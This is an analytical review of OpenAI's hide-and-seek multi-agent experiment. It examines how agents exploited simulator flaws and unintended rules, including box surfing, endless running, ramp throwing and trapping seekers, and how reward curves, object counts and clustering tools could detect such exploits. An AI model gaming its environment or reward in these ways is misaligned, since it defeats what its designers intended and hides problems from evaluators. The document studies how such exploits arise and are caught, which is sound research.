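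The hiders' solution looks sensible given the geometry. A fence around the whole food area would be about 2.7 times as long as one side of the room, so each of the seven boxes would have to span 38% of the room's width. In the episode that the paper illustrates, the hiders instead closed off the corner with two boxes. While two hiders pushed the seekers, the third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box and placed it so that the other two could still get out.

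The hiders had to get out because, under another rule, any hider too close to a wall after the preparation phase lost 1 point. Baker and colleagues added this penalty to keep the hiders near the food, and they also trained agents with two other versions of it.

| Penalty for hiders near a wall | Samples needed | How the hiders trapped the seekers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | One hider stayed in the enclosure with the seekers |
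| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | The hiders left before closing the enclosure |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion | The hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

If a sample is one time step of one game, the middle version took about 350 million games, close to the number the seekers needed to discover box surfing. The hiders learned the trick every time, though the penalty changed how long they took to learn it and how they carried it out. A large enough penalty for leaving the area made endless running pointless, because leaving was the whole strategy. In this trick, however, a hider can trap a seeker without going near the wall if it has something long to push with.

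The trick works because an "immobile" seeker can't act during the preparation phase, but others can still move it. It would have failed if the simulator had fixed the seekers to the floor until their release. The trick doesn't break the laws of mechanics, and people could do the same with furniture and an opponent who was unable to act.

The main game also starts with seekers that can't act, and boxes around a seeker would block its view as well as its path. Baker and colleagues don't report that hiders trapped seekers in this game. The hiders may have learned early to build forts around themselves and had little reason to try anything else, or the rooms and walls may have made the seekers harder to reach.

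### What made each behaviour possible

The five behaviours had at least four different causes, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

| Behaviour | What made it possible | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | The move action also pushes agents that are off the ground | Baker and colleagues explain it |
| Endless running | Leaving the play area cost nothing | OpenAI's caption |
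| Trapping seekers | Hiders can push seekers that can't yet act | Follows from the rules of the food protection game |
| Ramp throwing | An error in the contact calculation | OpenAI's caption blames contact physics, but the exact error is unknown |
| Ramp launching | A contact error, or ordinary mechanics helped by the push in the air | Inferred |

The way to remove an exploit depends on its cause. A better contact solver would not have prevented box surfing, endless running or the trap in the corner, because in those cases the simulator applied its rules as written. The designers could have stopped box surfing by making the move action work only on the ground. Shorter time steps would probably help prevent ramp throwing, but they would also slow down training.

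Grouping by cause also differs from how OpenAI presented the results. Baker and colleagues count box surfing as the fifth of their six strategies, and in the abstract they present these strategies as evidence that competition leads to sophisticated tool use. In the discussion, they give box surfing as the first example of agents "exploiting small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", followed by hiders running away. They call such behaviours "unwanted" and propose research into generating environments without them.

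The two descriptions are compatible, since surfing took a long sequence of well-timed actions and also depended on an unrealistic rule. But the count of six strategies depends on the designers' decision to leave that rule in place. The last strategy, locking the spare boxes, is a response to surfing, so without the rule both would probably have been missing. If the designers had kept endless running and treated surfing as the bug, they would have published a different list. They give no criterion for deciding which behaviour to remove. In practice, the hiders could still respond to surfing, whereas a hider that runs forever more or less ends the game.

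Baker and colleagues had already revised the arena before they recorded the six strategies. In their contribution note, they credit Baker with an "initial environment", and Baker and Kanitscheider with a "final environment" that Powell helped to design. The published rules include the boundary penalty, but the caption on endless running implies that the team had also trained agents without it. Endless running therefore comes from a version with no penalty, at least for hiders. Box surfing occurred in the published arena, and the corner trap occurred in the food protection game.

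Neither the paper, OpenAI's post nor the press reports identify the version of the environment in which ramp throwing and ramp launching occurred. The hiders may have thrown ramps only in an early arena that the team later fixed, or they may have continued to do so occasionally in the games where the six strategies emerged. The clips are also a selection. OpenAI mentions "many lessons learned along the way" and says that agents quite often exploit an environment in unintended ways, so the team may well have found and fixed other exploits that it never published.

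## Reward curves, object counts and automatic sorting of behaviour

OpenAI's clips and picture strips cover a few chosen games. The team also plotted training statistics, which summarise far more games than anyone could watch. Someone with only those plots could have noticed that hiders had begun moving and locking boxes before the seekers' release, but might well have missed hiders throwing ramps away.

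For the main game, Baker and colleagues plotted reward and a set of counts that track the boxes and ramps, showing the mean of three independent training runs and a dotted line for each run. The dotted lines are useful because a mean can make a sudden change look gradual. If a count jumped from 2 to 5 in every run, but at 340, 380 and 420 million episodes, the mean would rise in three steps of 1.

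### What the reward curve can show

The teams' rewards are opposite, so one team's reward curve is the other's turned upside down, apart from penalties for leaving the play area. If the hiders' reward rises, the hiders may have improved or the seekers may have got worse. If it stays flat, both teams may be improving at the same pace, or neither may be learning anything. Baker and colleagues make the same point and call reward an insufficient measure when several agents learn at once.

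Reward is hard to interpret during training because both teams keep changing. The researchers later tested finished policies in arenas with extra hiders, ramps or boxes. Only the arena differed in that test, and they accepted the hiders' reward as a "reasonably good measure" of how well the policies coped.

Later researchers have interpreted the reward curve differently. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) cite the experiment as a case in which behaviour changed substantially while the reward curve stayed smooth. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) cites it to support the view that swings in reward indicate a newly learned strategy. Both can be right, since a slow swing may accompany a new strategy without showing when the strategy began or what it was.

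In a footnote, Baker and colleagues report that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered surf defence, the last of the six strategies. The researchers think this is probably because teams of one or two hiders often don't have time to lock every box. An invented example, in which the three team sizes are equally common, shows how that could happen.

| Hiders in the team | Average score before surf defence | Average score afterwards |
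|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −60 |
| 2 | −20 | −45 |
| 3 | −20 | 0 |
| All games | −20 | −35 |

Here the largest hider teams have learned something valuable, but the seekers have also become better at box surfing and reduce the smaller teams' reward more. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the hiders were just losing. Plotting reward separately for each team size would test the explanation, but the paper has no such plot.

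### Why ratings don't solve the problem

Chess players deal with changing opponents by using Elo ratings, which Baker and colleagues consider along with TrueSkill, a later system that also estimates how uncertain each rating is. In the Elo system, the difference between two ratings predicts the result. Player A's expected score against player B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings and a win counts as 1. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 0.76 per game.

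Researchers would rate hide-and-seek agents by saving checkpoints throughout training and having them play one another. A seeker that wins more often against the same earlier hiders has improved, regardless of how the current hiders play. Researchers can therefore use ratings, but not reward, to distinguish steady progress on both sides from stagnation.

Ratings still don't show how the seeker improved. If one new seeker policy searches rooms faster and another has learned to surf on boxes, and each scores 0.76 against last month's hiders, both gain 200 points. Baker and colleagues object that ratings can't distinguish a new adaptation from an improvement in an old skill, which is the distinction that matters in a study of successive strategies. A single number per policy also can't represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

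### Eight counts of boxes and ramps

The object counts come closer to describing behaviour than the reward curves do. For boxes and for ramps, Baker and colleagues track the greatest movement of any one object, during the preparation phase and during the game. They also track how many objects of each kind are locked when the preparation phase ends and when the episode ends. The resulting eight curves show some strategies much more clearly than others.

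| Strategy | Change in the counts | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | None expected, since neither team uses objects | Invisible |
| Fort building | Hiders move and lock boxes "much more" during preparation | Clear |
| Ramp use | Ramps move more after preparation | An increase of unstated size |
| Ramp defence | Hiders should move and lock more ramps during preparation | Inferred from the strategy; the paper's text doesn't discuss it |
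| Box surfing | Boxes move more after preparation | "A slight increase" |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock more boxes during preparation | An increase of unstated size |

Fort building stands out because box movement and box locking both increase during the phase when only hiders can act. An analyst could infer that the hiders were moving boxes into place and wanted them to stay there. If the hiders' reward rose at the same time, the analyst could reasonably guess that they were building a barricade.

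Box surfing, the strategy that most surprised the team, shows up much less clearly. This may be partly because the count, according to the caption, is the greatest movement of any box "during the game". If that includes the preparation phase, a hider that drags one box 7 metres before the seekers are released sets the count at 7, and a seeker that later surfs 6 metres on another box doesn't change it. Even a count restricted to the main phase would record the same 6 metres whether the seeker rode the box or dragged it.

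Baker and colleagues criticise their own movement counts on similar grounds, because a total distance doesn't show direction. Moving a ramp 6 metres towards a fort to attack it adds as much to the count as moving it 6 metres away to defend the fort. Splitting the count by phase helps, since only hiders can move a ramp during preparation, but it doesn't show where the ramp went.

Agents can also move objects a lot without any purpose. OpenAI trained some agents with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely encountered. Of all the versions of this reward, the one based only on the boxes' positions led agents to move boxes the most. OpenAI says agents trained with this kind of reward moved objects in a "seemingly undirected fashion". They built nothing comparable to the hiders' shelters, but a plot of box movement alone would have made it look as if they were building a lot.

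Baker and colleagues got a more informative curve from a variant of hide-and-seek with food. Hiders could eat only while the whole team was out of sight, so the amount they ate depended on how long they stayed hidden. It fell as seekers learned to chase, rose when hiders built their first forts, levelled off when seekers began using ramps, and rose again when hiders learned to defend against ramps. The curve changed with each of these four strategies, but any other way of staying hidden would also have raised it.

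### Which exploits would the counts have caught?

The researchers could label the curves because they already knew the strategies from watching games. Their contribution note credits Ingmar Kanitscheider with the first results of tool use and with creating the statistics, but doesn't give the order. Anyone planning the experiment might have chosen the same eight curves in advance, because agents can do little with an object except move it and lock it, and there are two kinds of movable object and two phases. So he didn't necessarily design the counts around the six strategies.

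The exploits outside the six strategies are a fairer test of what the object counts can show. Suppose hiders had learned to throw ramps out of the arena in most games. Ramp movement during preparation would rise, as it does with ramp defence, but the number of locked ramps would not. Ramps would also move less in the main phase, because seekers couldn't reach them. An analyst might find that combination odd, but hiders that pulled ramps into their fort without locking them would produce the same pattern, so the counts would not reveal the faulty contact physics.

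If the throws were rare, they would hardly change the curves. Suppose the greatest ramp movement is 8 metres in 99 games out of 100, and in the remaining game a ramp flies 40 metres. That game raises the average by only 0.32 metres, which could easily be less than the variation between training runs. The individual game would be easy to spot, because two points inside the 18-metre square can't be more than about 25.5 metres apart. A count of ramps outside the square would also catch it, but only if someone thought to count them. Saving and watching the games with the most extreme values would need less foresight.

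Object counts would reveal some of the other exploits but not all. A hider that ran away endlessly with a box would push box movement far beyond its normal range, which would show up in the counts. A seeker that launched itself off a ramp would barely affect them, since it moves the ramp much as an ordinary climber does. Hiders that walled seekers into a corner would raise box movement during preparation, just as fort builders do. Baker and colleagues describe the versions of that trick as "similar fort-building behaviors", and it took a recording to show that the seekers were the ones inside.

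The OpenAI researchers expect good statistics to become harder and more expensive to design as environments grow, and propose testing agents on new tasks instead. Another option is for software to look for patterns in the recorded games without anyone specifying what to count.

### Sorting games without labels

Omidshafiei and colleagues, a team at Google Research, built such a system and called it MOHBA, for Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer. They motivate it with a toy game in which three agents earn reward by climbing any of three equally distant hills. Two training runs ended with similar rewards although the agents had gone to different hills. MOHBA doesn't use rewards at all, and it needs no access to the agents' networks. It works as follows:

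1. Researchers record many games as sequences of states and actions, and mix them together.
2. An encoder network reads a whole game and compresses it into one short vector for the game and one for each agent. In the team's main settings, each vector has four or eight numbers.
3. A second network receives the current state and one agent's vector, and tries to predict what that agent did next.
4. Training adjusts both networks to improve the predictions while keeping the vectors simple.
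5. Researchers plot the vectors in two dimensions and look for groups of nearby points.

The vectors have to capture something about behaviour because the state alone often doesn't determine the action. For example, when a hider is beside a ramp early in the preparation phase, a hider trained to the fort-building stage will usually walk past it, while one trained to the ramp-defence stage will grab it. The second network can predict which will happen only if the vector carries information that distinguishes the two policies.

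Formally, the system maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,i}\log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t, z_i)\Big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_i\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z_i\mid z)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is a recorded game, $z$ is the vector for the whole game and $z_i$ the vector for agent $i$. The first part rewards accurate predictions of each action $a_t^i$ in state $s_t$. In the second part, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the encoder's output $q$ departs from a simpler expected distribution $p$, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. The agents' vectors have to be largely predictable from the game's vector, which links individual behaviour to team behaviour. The distribution $p(z)$ is a mixture of eight bell curves, chosen because it makes groups easier to see. Finding groups is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the test is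 whether they match something real.

For hide-and-seek, the team used four checkpoints that OpenAI had released with labels: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. Two hiders played two seekers with three boxes and one ramp. The team recorded 100 games from each checkpoint, shuffled all 400 and withheld the labels during training. When they later coloured the points by label, the groups matched OpenAI's four strategies well, both for whole games and for individual agents.

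The groups of games from the fort-building and ramp-defence checkpoints lay slightly closer together than those from the ramp-use and ramp-defence checkpoints, although ramp use and ramp defence are consecutive stages of training. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that this is because seekers struggle to find the hiders in both fort-building and ramp-defence games, a resemblance that a reward curve can't show directly.

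The result is encouraging but limited. OpenAI's staff had already picked and named four moments in training at which they thought the agents behaved differently. Policies saved that far apart probably also differ in small habits, such as how fast they turn, and MOHBA may have used those habits to separate them. The MOHBA team judged the match from a plot and gave no accuracy score for hide-and-seek. They did measure a comparable accuracy in the hill-climbing game, where a small network used each game's vector to predict which of five levels of spread the agents had ended with. It was right 54% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the vectors had kept some of that information but lost much of it.

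The test also left out box surfing and surf defence, so it doesn't show whether MOHBA would have separated the strategy that surprised OpenAI. Ramp throwing would be even harder to separate if it was rare, because a strategy used in one game in a hundred would contribute only four points to a plot of 400.

Without OpenAI's labels, the plot would have shown unnamed groups of dots, and someone would have had to watch games from each group to learn what they had in common. Omidshafiei and colleagues had to do this in another experiment, where four agents each controlled one leg of a simulated ant. In one group of games with middling rewards, they found that one agent had learned a fairly good walking gait while the other three stayed still. The software had narrowed down which games to watch, but a person had to recognise the behaviour.

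The team says storing so many games is another practical obstacle. One of its ideas for future work is to save only games that don't fit the groups already found, which would also suit a search for new exploits.

### How many behaviours are there?

OpenAI counted six strategies. An automatic method also needs a threshold for how different behaviours must be to count as separate, and its count depends on that setting. *Learning from the Test* (2026) shows this for single simulated robots. Its method starts with every recorded run as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the distance between them exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold always reduced the number of behaviours, but for a two-legged walker, hundreds remained even at the highest of the three settings.

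A single vector for a whole game also lumps together different behaviours, such as a hider building and sitting still. Newer methods divide the recording into parts. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns each moment to a group, so the label can change when the agent's behaviour does. *Behavior Graphs* (2026) cuts robot recordings into short windows, groups similar windows, and diagrams which behaviours tend to follow which. Such a diagram of hide-and-seek might show an unfamiliar step between a seeker reaching a locked ramp and entering the fort, but a person would still have to watch that step to discover that the seeker was riding a box.

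### Agents built around named concepts

In *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues choose and name a list of facts before training starts, such as a teammate's position or whether it is carrying soup. Their agents must first estimate these facts and may then use only those estimates to choose an action. Researchers can replace one estimate with a fixed value and measure how much reward the team loses.

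Removing each agent's information about its partner can show whether teammates respond to one another or merely work side by side, which OpenAI's lock counts left open. Grupen did this in a cooking game where some pairs divided the work and others cooked separately at opposite ends of the kitchen. Reward collapsed for the pairs that shared the work and held steady for the others. The sharing pairs depended mainly on which way the partner was facing, which a viewer could easily have missed.

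Grupen also used the method on the kind of reward swing he associates with hide-and-seek. In a game of capture the flag, the red team went from losing to dominating within ten episodes of the plotted training. One red agent performed worse when he disturbed its estimates of itself, its home flag and the opposing attacker, which suggested it was defending the base. The other red agent depended on its estimates of both flags and all the other agents, as an attacker would. He then checked these roles against the agents' visible behaviour.

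The method can't be applied to the agents OpenAI released, because they have no such list of estimates. It is also limited to the concepts people put on the list, though *Escaping Local Views* (2026) explores concepts that the system learns without people specifying them. Even if a hide-and-seek agent had been built this way, with ramp positions on its list, the method would have given only partial warning of ramp throwing. Disturbing those estimates could show that the hiders' behaviour depended on ramp positions, but dragging ramps to the edge and locking them depends on those positions too.

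## Experiments that changed the game, and reruns by others

Recordings, counts and automatic sorting can show that a strategy has appeared, but to learn what it depended on, researchers have to change something and train the agents again. OpenAI changed the arena, the training procedure and the reward. Other groups have since retrained agents in OpenAI's arena or built similar games.

### Less variety in the arena

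The simulator normally varies the team sizes, boxes, starting positions and walls between episodes. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* gives results for seven versions of the arena, most of which remove some of this variety.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Strategies that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
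| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

The first three rows show that agents can develop all six strategies without teammates. A lone seeker learned to surf on boxes, and a lone hider learned to prevent box surfing.

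Without walls, teams of one to three stopped at ramp defence, and lone agents stopped at the second strategy. The first and fourth arenas differ only in their walls, so the walls must account for the two missing strategies, unless the difference was due to chance. Watching hiders barricade doorways, even many times, would show that they used walls, but not how far they would have got without them.

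Team size mattered only when there were no walls. Baker and colleagues don't explain why, but the reason may be the work needed to build a fort. In a room with one doorway, a lone hider may need to move only one box. In the open, it needs at least three long boxes to enclose itself and has 96 steps to fetch them all, whereas three hiders can fetch one each.

Baker and colleagues conclude more broadly from the table that random variation helps new strategies emerge. They point out that tool use is hard to discover because only a very specific set of actions raises the reward. Variation could help by occasionally producing an easy arena, such as one where a box starts beside a doorway.

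The table is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Fixing the boxes or the starting positions never changed the number of strategies. The number fell only when OpenAI removed the walls or, in arenas without walls, reduced the teams to one agent. Both changes remove something useful to the agents as well as a source of randomness, and either loss could explain the drop. A version with the same walls in every episode would separate the two explanations, but the table doesn't include one. The quadrant arena comes close, since only its doors vary, and its agents developed four strategies. But hiders there can't lock ramps, so seekers never get the locked ramp they climbed in the main arena to start surfing.

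The moving shields resemble the endless running that OpenAI had tried to eliminate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says the running occurred in the first builds of the arena, which had no boundary, and that the designers wanted strategies a human player might try. When OpenAI removed the walls, lone hiders again ran off, behind a box. Baker and colleagues don't say whether the boundary penalty applied in those runs. A shield blocks the view from one side as soon as the hider grabs it, while a fort in the open is of little use until it is nearly complete. A lone hider could therefore easily settle for the shield.

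Baker and colleagues write that two smaller rule changes could also "drastically increase" the training needed, but they give no figures for either. One was changing the minimum number of long boxes, and the other was giving each agent its own locks instead of one lock per team.

### The same arena with different training

OpenAI also kept the arena the same and varied the *batch size*, which is the amount of recorded play that training averages over each time it adjusts the network. The default is 64,000 chunks of ten time steps each. With 32,000 chunks, the agents needed only slightly more games to reach ramp defence, but more hours. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, they didn't reach it.

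The paper says the two smallest settings "never converged". OpenAI's post says only that they never reached ramp defence "in the allotted number of episodes", which leaves open whether these agents would have reached it with more training.

Small batches are a problem when useful events are rare. Suppose one chunk in 10,000 shows a hider dragging a ramp out of a seeker's reach. A batch of 64,000 contains about six such chunks on average, and only about one batch in 600 contains none. A batch of 8,000 contains 0.8 on average, and 45% of batches contain none. The games supply the same total number of examples either way, but with the smaller batches most adjustments reflect one example or none, and a single example may have ended well or badly by luck. Baker and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

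Larger networks also learned from fewer games. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI and DeepMind teach AI to work as a team*, increasing the number of parameters from 0.5 million to 5.8 million made the agents 2.2 times as efficient in their use of games.

The value network normally receives the complete state of the arena. When OpenAI limited it to what each agent could observe, agents trained with the same amount of computation never progressed beyond using ramps.

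Both sets of agents played with the same observations, actions and kind of policy network, because the value network is used only in training. The hiders that failed to learn ramp defence were physically able to carry it out, and the default agents learned it with the same kind of network. Someone who watched only recordings of the failed runs might have concluded that ramp use was the last strategy the arena allowed.

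A likely reason is that a value network with a limited view gives noisier grades. For example, two hiders may be in a finished fort with a seeker somewhere behind the wall. If the seeker is dragging a ramp towards them, they are about to lose most of their remaining points. If it is at the far end of the arena, they are fairly safe. A value network that can't distinguish these situations has to predict something in between for both. The grade for the hiders' earlier decision to leave the ramp alone then depends heavily on where the seeker was.

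OpenAI also tried giving each agent its own network weights. The agents still developed all six strategies, but needed more games. When hiders and seekers share weights, something the network learns while playing seeker, such as how to handle a ramp, might help it when it plays hider. This may speed up learning, but the agents can develop the strategies without shared weights.

The first four strategies don't depend on the attention layer either. A simpler network that encodes each object and pools the results also reached ramp defence. It needed more games but slightly less time, because attention takes more computation per game.

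### Rewarding novelty instead of hiding

Baker and colleagues claim that competition produced the strategies. To support this, they trained agents with the same network design and training settings but replaced the hide-and-seek reward with *intrinsic motivation*, a reward for encountering something new.

Their main method, count-based exploration, keeps a count $N(S)$ of how often each situation $S$ has occurred and pays the agent

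$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(S)}}$$

An agent earns 0.1 for its first visit to a situation, 0.05 for its fourth and 0.01 for its hundredth, so it does best by moving on to situations it has rarely visited. The researchers determine what counts as a different situation by choosing which facts to include in $S$.

Agents moved boxes most when $S$ contained only the boxes' positions, and less when OpenAI added rotation and velocity. They moved boxes even less when $S$ contained everything a hide-and-seek agent observes.

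Counting more measurements gives the agent ways to reach new situations without carrying boxes around. OpenAI divides each measurement into 30 ranges. One box's position on the floor has two coordinates and therefore 900 possible values, and the agent has to carry the box around to see them all. Adding the box's angle and two components of its velocity raises the total to 30⁵, or 24.3 million, and the agent can then keep producing new situations by spinning the box on the spot. If the agent's own position also counts, it can reach new situations without touching a box. OpenAI's method compresses the measurements before counting them, so these numbers are only illustrative.

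OpenAI also tried random network distillation, which is designed for long descriptions. It uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output. The prediction is usually poor in unfamiliar situations, so the error can serve as a reward for novelty. Agents trained this way with the full description did slightly better than those trained by counting.

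Two of the comparisons changed more than one thing. The agents with the shorter descriptions were alone in the arena, while those with the full description were in groups of one to three, so the final fall in box movement may have come partly from the extra agents. OpenAI also started the novelty-seeking agents and their objects in a quarter of the arena to give them more to explore, whereas hide-and-seek agents started anywhere in the arena.

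The experiment shows that a grab action, a lock action and this kind of network don't produce forts on their own. But an agent with nobody to hide from has no reason to build a fort, even if its network could learn to. Because the experiment removes the opponents, it can't show whether they also have to keep learning, which is the central idea of an autocurriculum. A closer test, which Baker and colleagues don't report, would train hiders against seekers that stop learning once they can chase. Those hiders should learn to build forts but have no reason to move ramps.

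### Food that changed where hiders built

When OpenAI added food to hide-and-seek, it predicted that if hiders build wherever they are best hidden, rewarding them for being somewhere else should make them move their fort. The researchers put five food pellets in the middle of the arena, in an area a quarter as wide as the room. After the preparation phase, each pellet gave the hiders +1 at every time step if a hider was near enough to eat it and all the hiders were out of sight. A team eating all five pellets earned five points per step, compared with one point for staying hidden.

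In the episode that the paper illustrates, the hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena and then build their fort around the food. This suggests that this kind of training doesn't always lead hiders to build in the same place. But Baker and colleagues don't publish a map of fort locations with and without food, so the evidence for the change in location is one episode and a curve of how much the hiders ate.

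A second version provides better evidence because OpenAI varied the size of the food area. Three hiders had eight long boxes in an arena with no outer walls. A single pellet disappeared when a hider came close and reappeared elsewhere in that area, a central square, so the hiders could guarantee access to it only by building a fort around the whole square.

| Width of the food square, compared with the arena | What the hiders learned | Samples needed |
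|---|---|---|
| One sixth | A fort around the whole square | 15 billion |
| One fifth | A fort around the whole square | 45 billion |
| One quarter | A small fort for themselves, ignoring the food | |

Widening the square by a fifth tripled the training needed, and when it was widened by a further quarter, the hiders no longer built the large fort. They may not have discovered the largest fort, or it may not have been worth building. To enclose a square a quarter of the arena's width, each of the eight boxes would have to span an eighth of that width, and Baker and colleagues don't say whether the boxes were long enough.

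### Retraining in OpenAI's arena

A group led from Tsinghua University has used OpenAI's hide-and-seek environment in two papers about faster training. Yi Wu, one of the seven researchers on the original experiment, co-authored both papers, so these reruns are not fully independent of OpenAI's work.

In *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained ramp use separately from the game's other strategies. Their arena has a closed room in one corner, a ramp, one seeker and one hider. Only the seeker learns, and it earns a reward only by getting into the room.

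Their method, VACL, controls where each practice game starts. It begins with the ramp against the wall and the seeker beside the ramp. Once the seeker succeeds reliably from one starting position, the method adds nearby ones, until the starting positions cover the whole arena. After 25 million time steps on one desktop machine, the seeker succeeded 99.7% of the time. With the same amount of training from starting positions chosen evenly at random, it succeeded 15.3% of the time, and results varied widely between runs.

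Both seekers had the same body, ramp and physics, so the ramp must have been climbable. The difficulty was encountering successful climbs often enough to learn from them. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for why seekers took so long to start using ramps in OpenAI's experiment.

The VACL result also qualifies OpenAI's account of why strategies appear. VACL's seeker learned to use a ramp against a hider that never adapted, so a well-chosen series of starting positions can replace an opponent that learns. It is hard to say how much computation this saves, because the tasks differed. OpenAI's seekers needed another 75 million episodes, about 18 billion time steps, to learn ramp use after hiders first built forts, but they had to find moving hiders in an arena that was different each time.

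The group's second paper, *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), restored the contest between two learning teams. It used a quadrant arena with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Its method, SACL, stores situations from earlier games and starts 70% of new games from one of them. It favours situations where the value networks' predictions are changing quickly or where the two teams' predictions disagree. While hiders were learning to build forts, most of the stored situations had them already inside the room.

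The agents developed all four strategies known from this arena, using half as many samples as ordinary self-play. The researchers marked the boundaries between strategies at turning points in the hiders' reward, which they could do because they already knew which strategies to expect. The reward fell to about −20 during chasing, rose to 30 when the hiders built forts, dropped to 25 when the seeker used the ramp, and reached 40 when the hiders defended against the ramp. The researchers published traces of games from each stage.

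In OpenAI's quadrant arena, hiders couldn't lock the ramp, and they defended against it by pulling it into the room. In SACL's rerun, hiders could lock the ramp, and they either brought it inside or pushed it well away from the wall and locked it. Being able to lock the ramp is a plausible reason for the second defence, though the two arenas also differ in their numbers of boxes and agents.

The SACL researchers treat ramp defence as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own strategy. OpenAI's team also expected ramp defence to be the last strategy, but was wrong about the main arena. The assumption is safer in the SACL arena, where the only box is locked in the doorway and the seeker has nothing to surf on, so the absence of box surfing there isn't evidence against OpenAI's result. OpenAI saw all six strategies in several set-ups, including one-on-one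 games and games in which each agent had its own weights, so box surfing was not an accident of one training run.

### New simulators

Some later researchers borrowed the idea of the game but not the simulator. In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) trained agents that can fly. They left out ramps, since a flying seeker doesn't need one, and gave hiders doorways and windows to block. They report that the agents chased and built forts.

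Despite its title, the paper by Kamal and colleagues is a poor test of OpenAI's main claim. OpenAI gave no reward for moving objects, whereas Kamal and colleagues rewarded hiders for closing a door or window and trained them on four increasingly difficult levels. Their most useful comparison is between training with and without those levels. After 3.3 million steps without the levels, the hiders had only learned to run away.

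Kamal and colleagues also say that their hiders learned to shelter after 2.3 million steps, compared with about 25 million for OpenAI's. But OpenAI's figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, so it equals about 6 billion steps. Even in the same units, the games are too different for the comparison to mean much.

*Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) uses a simulator built in the Unity game engine, and its agents receive images instead of coordinates. The researchers trained each version for 8 million steps, then recorded 100 episodes of each with the same random seed to make the versions easier to compare. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) introduced a fast engine and describes the grid-world software Mini-Grid as its closest relative. Neither simulator runs OpenAI's arena on MuJoCo, so their results cannot confirm the ramp exploits.

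*An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest reimplementation of OpenAI's game. It uses an engine called Madrona, which runs many separate arenas at once on a single graphics processor and simulates over 1.9 million steps per second. At that speed, simulating the 31.7 billion steps that OpenAI's agents needed to reach ramp defence would take about 4.6 hours, and simulating the 380 million episodes before box surfing would take about 13 hours. Training the networks would take additional time.

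Madrona could also help separate the causes of the exploits, because it uses its own physics code instead of MuJoCo. If the new version keeps OpenAI's rules for moving and grabbing, box surfing should still be possible. Ramp throwing, which relied on MuJoCo's contact errors, should disappear or take a different form. Ramp launching may or may not appear, and either result would give evidence about its cause, which is still unclear. But Madrona's physics engine has errors of its own, so researchers would still need to check the seeker's energy in any launch.

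Shacklett and colleagues published a simplified outline of their program. It turns a move action into a force on the agent and shows no check that the agent is on the ground. The outline omits most details, so we can't tell from it whether their agents could surf.

### Training a new policy or testing a finished one

In nearly all these experiments, researchers change the arena or the reward, train a new policy, and compare its behavior with the old one's. The comparison shows which conditions training needs to produce a strategy, but not what a finished policy responds to during a game.

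A hider that has learned surf defence locks every spare box. Its network may have learned that an unlocked box is dangerous when a seeker can reach a ramp, or it may have learned only to lock every box it comes across. Every episode of the main game contains two ramps, so both policies would have behaved similarly and earned similar rewards throughout training.

A researcher could place a trained hider in an arena without ramps, where seekers can't climb onto a box. If the hider left the spare boxes unlocked, that would show that its behaviour depends on ramps in some way. If it still locked them, the result would be harder to interpret, because a hider sees only what is in front of it and can't easily tell an arena with no ramps from one where the ramps are out of sight.

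## Tests of the trained agents on new tasks

OpenAI tested the trained agents in hide-and-seek games with more hiders and objects, without training them further, and it also tried the trained networks on five new tasks. It doesn't report moving trained hiders to an arena without ramps.

### More hiders, ramps and boxes

During training, no game had more than three hiders, two ramps or nine boxes. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes, in an appendix, games with four to six hiders, or with extra ramps or boxes. The hiders' reward fell gradually as the numbers rose beyond those in training.

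Some decline was likely even if every hider stayed as good as before, because the whole team loses when a seeker sees one member. Suppose each of $n$ hiders is out of sight at a given step with probability $p$, independently of the others. The team's average reward per step is then

$$2p^n - 1$$

With $p$ at 0.9, this is 0.46 for three hiders, 0.31 for four and 0.06 for six. Real hiders often share a fort, so their chances aren't independent and the drop should be smaller. Extra ramps and boxes also give hiders more to secure in the same 96 steps. The seekers were in unfamiliar arenas too, and if they played worse there, that would have raised the hiders' reward.

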